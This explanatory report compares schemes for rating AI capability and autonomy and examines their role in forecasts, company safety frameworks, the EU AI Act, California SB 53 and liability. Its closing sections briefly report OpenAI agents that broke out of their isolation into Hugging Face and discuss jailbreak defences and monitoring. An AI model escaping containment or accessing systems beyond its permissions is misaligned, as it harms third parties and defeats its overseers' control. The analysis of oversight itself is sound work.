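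Profiles also don't settle what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole product, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. But a model that can search the web may answer a history question without remembering anything, so the question would no longer test memory. They compare treating such an answer as evidence of memory to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

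### One coding agent on three scales

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read and edit a program's files, run tests and submit the result for review. Its users can choose which actions need their approval. Suppose an online shop asks it to find out why customers in some time zones see the wrong delivery date. It plans the repair, changes the code and tests it without consulting anyone, but it must ask before installing new software. An engineer reviews the finished change before it goes live.

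The first step in using DeepMind's grid is to decide whether to rate the coding product or the model inside it. Coding is a defined set of tasks, so the product belongs in the narrow column. Expert (Level 3) seems a fair rating for well-described faults like this one, though a firm rating would require comparing the product with a sample of professional programmers. The model can do much more than write code, so it belongs in the general column. Competent AGI is a defensible rating there, but someone who treats lasting learning as a requirement could keep the model at Emerging.

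The level on Feng and colleagues' scale depends on what the engineer does. The engineer only approves important steps and doesn't plan the repair or advise on it, so this is Level 4. The engineer is also free to edit the same files at any moment, which is typical of Level 2, but Level 4 fits better because the shop doesn't expect the engineer to edit them.

Zheng and colleagues put advanced coding agents at C4, and this agent qualifies because it works out its own steps from a goal. When assigning permission levels, they treat a change to stored code as reversible because programmers keep the earlier versions. The repair waits for the engineer's review, so the shop is allowing the agent permission level A3.

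| Scheme | Rating | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's grid | Expert Narrow AI (3) | A better or worse model, or a different sample of programmers |
| Five user roles | Approver (4) | Settings that make the agent consult the engineer about its plan |
| Capability | C4 | Removing its tools, or using a model that plans badly |
| Permission | A3 | Letting it release changes without review |

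Some of these differences reflect facts about the system. The gap between C4 and A3 means the agent could do more than the shop allows. If the shop made the agent consult the engineer about every plan, the agent's user-role level would fall from 4 to 3, but its capability rating and its place on DeepMind's grid would stay the same. If the shop used the same model in a chat window with no access to the files, the capability rating would drop to about C2, because the model could only give advice, even though it would know as much about programming as before.

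Other differences come from the scales. Under the same arrangement, the agent gets a 4 for autonomy from Feng and colleagues, whose fourth level covers occasional approval, and a 3 from Zheng and colleagues, whose third level covers reviewed, reversible work. The 3 on DeepMind's grid and the 4 for capability don't conflict, because the first compares the agent's results with those of programmers and the second describes how it plans. A manager who bought only agents rated "Level 3 or below" could accept or reject this one depending on which scale the seller had used.

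## Have AI levels made forecasts of AI better?

There is little sign that AI levels have made forecasts better. Most forecasts that name a level are impossible to score because there is no agreed test for reaching it. Forecasts of measurable things, such as benchmark results, are much easier to score. In most of those now due, forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, whereas forecasters of self-driving cars usually overestimated it.

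### DeepMind's ratings, three years later

Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging AGI overall. They considered the systems already Competent at short essays and simple coding, but still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual questions.

The mathematics rating is out of date. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by September 2026 AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. In the same month, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98% of 50 unpublished research-level physics problems. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day.

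Someone using the 2023 grid today could easily argue that the best models are Competent AGI, and perhaps Expert. Morris and colleagues explained that a tester can rule out a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, but confirming a level requires a broad benchmark, which they didn't provide. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind still saw a lack of empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence. So there is no agreed way to score a 2023 forecast of "Competent AGI by 2026", even though AI has clearly improved enormously.

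Morris and colleagues also predicted that fully autonomous agents, such as personal assistants, would probably become practical only at Exceptional AGI or above. This prediction is hard to refute because there is no test for either full autonomy or Exceptional AGI. If an agent works well unsupervised, a defender of the prediction can reply that it isn't fully autonomous, or that the model inside it is already Exceptional.

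### OpenAI's stages and its research intern

In July 2024 OpenAI told its staff that it was close to the second of its five stages, Reasoners. Two months later it released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The release fits the prediction, but the prediction gave no date, and there is no agreed test for a Reasoner.

Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported that OpenAI did set a date for its next goal, an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that the company had reached this goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

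OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Agents had also become more successful since January at tasks of several lengths, although an AI classifier judged success and the figures exclude sessions with an uncertain outcome. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

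The definition of an intern includes human direction, so a system that needs help can still qualify. But the definition doesn't specify a success rate or a limit on the help. A reader who expects an intern to finish most three-day tasks with one or two corrections could conclude from the same evidence that OpenAI missed its goal. Fortune (2026) sensibly reported that OpenAI had succeeded by its own metrics.

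The next deadline, for an automated AI researcher, is March 2028. OpenAI could make that forecast much easier to score by publishing the tasks, the required success rate and how much help is allowed before then.

A forecast that gets the date wrong is more useful than one with no agreed test, because the forecaster can learn from the mistake. The table compares OpenAI's forecasts with two that Todd scored.

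| Forecast | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem in about 2054 (median) | Fairly clear | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier |
| Todd, 2025: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Clear | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI, 2024: close to the Reasoner stage | None, and no date | Impossible to score |
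| OpenAI, 2025: a research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI's own | Met, by OpenAI's measurements |

Todd learned from his mistakes that he had expected too large a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new results, and that he had put too little weight on the faster progress that began in 2024. It is hard to see any lesson in the third row.

### Solving famous problems and misjudging proposals

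Forecasters who extrapolate from one level to the next assume that progress can be measured on a single scale. The results from 2026 fit that assumption badly.

In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to the 50% expected by chance, although those two were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

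The test is so small that random guessing would score 60% or more about one time in 25, so Fable 5 may have had some luck. The human standard is also less reliable than it looks. Researchers' agreement was only 53% until they discussed the proposals in pairs, and the team kept only preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence. The study is good evidence that models hadn't clearly mastered this kind of judgement, but weak evidence about how far behind they were.

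Epoch AI, a research group, instead tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This first version of the test used only one human method, so the figure could be quite different for another.

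Even "research taste", the ability to choose good problems and experiments, isn't a single skill. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models a fixed research problem and had them design the experiments while a separate AI wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

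Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in *IdeaTaste*. Models working from the literature up to 2025 roughly matched the broad directions that researchers took in 2026 but did much worse on concrete approaches. But the benchmark rewards proposals for resembling what people went on to publish, so an excellent but unfashionable idea would score badly.

Morris and colleagues expected abilities to be uneven and recommended that developers publish the mixture of levels for each model. The grid can therefore still describe uneven systems, but unevenness makes it harder to forecast when a system will reach a given level. A system that must meet a standard on most tasks will do so only when enough of its weaker abilities improve, so progress in its best subject is little help in predicting the date.

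Weak abilities can also improve suddenly. Every leading model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% using an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. The low initial scores did not mean that high scores were far off.

### Milestones built for forecasting

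The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a ladder designed for predicting dates. Its main milestones concern the automation of AI research:

- **Automated Coder:** The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.
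- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

The forecasters give a causal argument for this order. Automated coders would let a company build and run experiments faster. The experiments would improve its training methods, and better methods would produce models that are also better at choosing experiments. Those models would then speed up the next round. Limited computing power and the need to train a new model before the company can benefit from a new method both slow the process.

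Unlike OpenAI's stages, the milestones come with dates and probabilities, but they are defined by hypothetical tests. No company is likely to face a choice between firing its engineers and giving up AI, so outsiders would have to guess which it would prefer.

The group's more measurable predictions have been easier to check. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a path to superhuman AI with numerical predictions in *AI 2027*. They considered 2027 the most likely year, although their median dates were later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measured quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later revised this to 75%. The scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic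 was earning about $65 billion.

### How an early error reaches the last date

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) includes a simple calculation that shows how much the date of the first milestone, the Automated Coder, depends on three estimates. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

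Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the other two milestones comes six months after the one before. The table gives the number of months from August 2026.

| What turns out to be wrong | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 27 | 33 |
| The speed-up in August was 1.2, not 2 | 33 | 39 | 45 |
| The gain doubles every 7.5 months, and the later steps also take half as long again | 32 | 41 | 50 |

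The figure of 1.2 is the top of the range in a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, although METR thought its result was probably too low. If 1.2 is right, every milestone arrives a year later, even if the forecaster is correct about everything after the first step. A wrong growth rate causes larger errors when it affects every step. In the last row, the first milestone is 11 months late and the last is 17 months late.

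The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved a great deal. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group changed its forecasts little and felt somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of predicting the Automated Coder had given him nearly the same answer.

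Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the most aggressive of their August forecasts, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

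The forecasters all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

The surprise suggests that agreement between several methods deserves less weight than Kokotajlo gave it, though one surprise doesn't prove that the August forecasts were badly calibrated. Most of the November methods again give similar dates, from early 2027 to mid-2028, and some rely on the same METR estimate. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration from all causes was only 1.3 times, which would make AI's contribution much less startling.

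Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the more basic objection that the November evidence is about automating AI research, while the last milestone requires AI to match top experts in nearly every field. Sceptics think that step could take much longer because companies would need data from outside AI research. An AI that excels at improving training methods might still have to wait months for the results of a drug trial. Tadepalli takes no firm position on how serious this bottleneck is, but he is right that faster AI research doesn't rule it out.

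### Task lengths and AGI questions

METR's time horizon is a continuous alternative to levels. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time for a stricter version. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours fails at one in five tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

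A forecaster can predict such a number for any date and later measure the error. Most participants in a forecasting panel that Todd joined in 2025 expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. Models reached that level in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which looked about right in October. The panel could not have checked forecasts of "Expert AGI" in this way.

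A time horizon is harder to connect to anything people care about. In August the AI Futures Project started using other measures alongside it, partly because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports METR's November results, also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

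High benchmark scores can also overstate how much of a job AI can do. Epoch AI gave models some of its regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models averaged 65% when staff held them to the standards they expect of human work.

The choice of unit can determine whether progress appears to be accelerating. In Sherburn's tests of experimental design, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores on the same tasks have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. A continuous measure therefore doesn't remove the problem of comparing the size of steps.

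Forecasters can also list the exact conditions that count as AGI, as the forecasting site Metaculus has done. For its question about "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a Turing test, do well on a test of common-sense language understanding, beat three-quarters of students on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. A harder question also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car.

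These conditions make the questions much easier to settle than DeepMind's levels, but small details can decide the answer. The exam condition allows fewer than ten past papers in the training data, so a model that can solve a Millennium problem might fail because its training data included more. An AI that could do all office work might not meet the conditions of the harder question because it couldn't control a robot well enough to build the car, so forecasters who give different dates for "AGI" on Metaculus may disagree only about robotics.

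Forecasters could combine levels with measurement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the percentage of its research tasks at each level of automation, which gave a date of late 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. A percentage can rise steadily while the company's overall level stays the same, so it gives forecasters more data to extrapolate from. But the forecast still depends on how Anthropic classifies its tasks.

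Neither Todd's review nor the AI Futures Project's grading compares the accuracy of forecasts made with and without levels, and no known study does. Researchers could make this comparison by randomly splitting forecasters into two groups, asking both the same questions about measurable events, showing only one group a scale of AI levels, and comparing the groups' Brier scores once the answers are known.

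## How do AI levels enter safety policies and law?

AI developers use levels to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. California can now penalise a large developer for not following its published safety framework. Under the EU's code of practice, developers are expected to define their own risk tiers. Autonomy levels have influenced regulators less so far, except in specialised fields such as aviation.

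### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold combines a test for a dangerous ability, a level that counts as too high, and the safeguards it triggers. Suppose a developer worries that its chatbot could help someone with a biology degree make a weapon. It can't safely test this directly, so it uses substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods and long sessions in which experts try to extract dangerous advice. If the model does too well, the developer filters the model's answers and guards its weights more closely. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they need guarding because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters.

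Readiness gates tempt managers to overrate a technology, whereas capability thresholds tempt developers to underrate a model, because a high level costs money and can delay a release. The rule for handling unclear test results therefore matters a lot. In October 2024 Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Under that rule, unclear test results lead to stronger safeguards.

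This makes sense if releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be much more harmful than adding unnecessary ones. If it would do 100 times as much harm, effective safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%.

### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months.

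| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the levels | AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for safeguards on existing models | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that evades human control |
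| What a threshold triggers | Planned safeguards for that danger | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | Security measures and a review of the safety case before release |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns the High level to models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level to models that could open up new ones. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) includes early-warning tests, which should trigger an alert before a model reaches the critical level, so that the company has time to prepare.

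Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) originally classified both models and safeguards, but since 2024 they have classified only safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic observed that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Giving a whole model one number would mean assuming that its capabilities all advance together.

### From evidence to decision: ASL-3 in May 2025

Anthropic's threshold for its third level, ASL-3, covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company decided that Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards.

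Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to stay at ASL-2. But it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, so the company decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next leading model, whether or not that model needed them. That model, Opus 4, did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on several tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried.

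Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because it "could not rule out the need" for that level, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. It kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the lower level was enough. It ruled out the need for ASL-4, and it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Anthropic used other AI models to check requests to Opus 4 and its answers, and to block a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. It allowed exemptions for organisations it had vetted. It also paid outsiders to find "universal jailbreaks", prompting tricks that reliably get past the defences. To protect the model's weights, it limited how fast data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise sensitive steps. These security measures were meant to stop criminals and other non-state thieves, not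 governments.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to meet. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats the standard covered. The company argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. That may well be right, but a standard that a company can edit shortly before meeting it isn't the kind of requirement a regulator would set.

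### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI used the same reasoning for Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Astra being Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

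OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring required by these safeguards adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The company also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, partly because some of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

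On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the framework's highest level, and set out the safeguards for releasing it. Even a model at that level can therefore be released with safeguards. OpenAI plans to revise the framework soon to cover training more fully.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as the research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that general promise. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone.

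Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding. Every three to six months it also publishes a report on the risks of its models, which outsiders review in some circumstances. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company clearly has the lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and the company has fallen behind them.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A lengthy laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had given priority to growth and competition over safety. Third, no company could meet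 the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND considers its top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it will require help from national security agencies.

The ambiguity explains why the thresholds didn't persuade other companies and governments to act, but it doesn't justify weaker promises from Anthropic, which had responded to the same ambiguity in May 2025 by taking precautions. The argument about competitors is stronger. If one careful developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. But this is a prediction about a situation that Anthropic acknowledges "has not yet arisen".

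The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should judge each revision on its merits, because companies that fear criticism for any change will keep rules that don't work. Both points can be true, since the new policy may be better than the old one and still let down an employee who joined because of the promise to pause.

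### A threshold that contains a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been especially hard to apply. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI capabilities improve at twice the normal pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seem likely to accelerate further.

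Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally achieve a ninefold gain each year, from three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient. Doubling that pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year, not an 18-fold one.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. With the ninefold baseline, that would be a 76-fold gain a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two, a difference much too small to matter for safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible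 that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

Anthropic had also just changed the definition, specifying on 8 July that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if AI tools were making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met it, but was uncertain. Acting on a forecast is reasonable here, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is over. But Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give dates or the expected acceleration, so nobody outside Anthropic can score the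 forecast. METR knows more but can't share it, since *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Meeting the threshold triggers plans such as recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Later in November, Anthropic's chief executive called for legislation rather than voluntary policies alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal requirements for risk assessment, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies, as well as limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

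### The EU: uses, computing power and risk tiers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly classifies AI by use rather than ability. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as sorting job applications, and requires disclosure for others, such as chatbots. The same model can therefore fall into different categories if one customer uses it to choose staff and another uses it to suggest recipes. The Act requires human oversight of a high-risk system to suit its "level of autonomy", but doesn't define a scale of autonomy.

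The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Computing power is easier to measure than danger, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is well below the threshold, and it would be just as dangerous. The European Commission can designate such smaller models individually. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that it doesn't pose a systemic risk.

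The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, uses levels like those in company safety policies. Developers that sign its safety chapter define measurable risk tiers for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, normally based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

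That requirement makes the tiers forecasts that officials could eventually check for accuracy. Comparing companies would be difficult because each defines its own tiers. Although the code is voluntary, the Act's duties are binding, and the Commission can fine a developer that breaches them up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### How California makes a voluntary level enforceable

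California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they set for identifying catastrophic capabilities and the safeguards they apply.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a developer doesn't follow its own safety framework. Suppose a framework promises to filter every conversation with a model that reaches the framework's Level 3 for biological weapons, but the developer quietly turns off the filter on such a model for a large customer. Without the law, this would mainly damage the developer's reputation, but under SB 53 it could also lead to a penalty.

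The penalty is small for the largest developers. In September 2026 Anthropic was earning $1 million about every eight minutes. The developer in the example could also have legally changed its promise, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

The levels in companies' better-known safety policies are directly enforceable only if the companies repeat them in the documents they write to comply with the law. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, not in its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53 and the EU code, and describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a company that misreported a model's level elsewhere.

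Making promises enforceable also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. A developer that writes "we will use appropriate filters" is much harder to penalise than one that promises to filter every conversation.

### Autonomy levels in aviation

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, uses autonomy levels in its guidance on approving machine-learning systems. Suppose a storm closes a plane's destination airport during the flight. A Level 1 system helps the pilot by highlighting the storm on a map (1A) or suggesting another airport (1B). A Level 2 system works in a team with the pilot, carrying out tasks the pilot has assigned (2A) or adjusting the plan jointly (2B). A Level 3 system decides and acts by itself, either with the possibility of human override (3A) or without it (3B). EASA's detailed guidance from March 2024 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

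The level helps determine what evidence an applicant needs, for example about how well the crew can understand the system's advice. But EASA also considers how serious a failure would be, so a Level 1 system whose bad advice could contribute to a crash may face stricter checks than a Level 2 system that could only inconvenience the crew.

### Certificates for AI agents

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for AI agents. A certificate would state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. Other developers and other agents could read it before working with the agent.

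To get a certificate, a developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", which is like a safety case but is meant to show that the agent stays at or below a certain autonomy level. An outside body, such as a government institute, a charity or a company, would run private tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool, such as one for editing a customer database, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

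Certificates could also help safety policies, some of which treat an agent's ability to finish a task alone as a sign of danger. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that fails unless a user gives a simple approval. A pass-or-fail test would rate the second as safer, even though a single click from the user makes it about as risky as the first.

### Liability that depends on the level

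Some researchers want to use autonomy levels to decide who pays when an agent causes harm. Under this approach, the less a user can control the agent, the more responsibility the company behind it has. Zheng and colleagues cite Soder and colleagues (2025) as an example. The approach resembles Britain's scheme for self-driving cars.

Suppose a small firm's agent pays a forged invoice for £20,000. If an employee had to approve each payment and approved this one, the firm would bear most of the loss. If the agent worked at the observer level, where the employee could only watch or switch it off, the developer would bear more of it.

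Zheng and colleagues, writing about ExxonMobil's own agents, instead hold that at their highest permission level, the organisation that delegated its authority to the agent is accountable. Under that principle, the small firm would be responsible for the payment even though nobody there approved it. This is reasonable for an oil company that tests its agents and sets their limits, but harsh on a small firm that can't inspect the product it bought. A court could hold the firm responsible to outsiders but let it recover money from the developer if the agent was defective.

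### Who sets the level, and what it limits

Certificates and liability rules both give developers reasons to choose the level that suits them, much as carmakers can avoid stricter rules by keeping a system at Level 2. A developer could add an approval button that users press hundreds of times a day, call them approvers and leave them with the blame. Feng and colleagues propose outside testing to address the problem of self-assigned levels.

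An outside test is reliable only if the tester is independent and has enough access. A company that sells certificates to developers might be reluctant to deny them, and even an evaluator with unusual access may be unable to publish its best evidence, as METR's experience at Anthropic shows. A short test may also miss how carelessly people approve requests after months of use. Courts can correct some of these problems by considering more than the label, as the Florida jury did in the Tesla case.

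The other objection is that people may mistake a limit on what an agent is allowed to do for a limit on what it can do. An agent that must ask before every action can still be skilled at hacking, and anyone who steals its weights can remove the approval requirement. One response is to rate capability and permission separately, as Zheng and colleagues do. Feng and colleagues' certificates would also have to list the agent's model and tools.

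Separate ratings show the difference, but they don't enforce the limit. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. An accurate certificate of their permissions would not have protected Hugging Face. For agents this capable, a regulator would need to test whether they can get past the barriers, as well as check how often they ask for approval.
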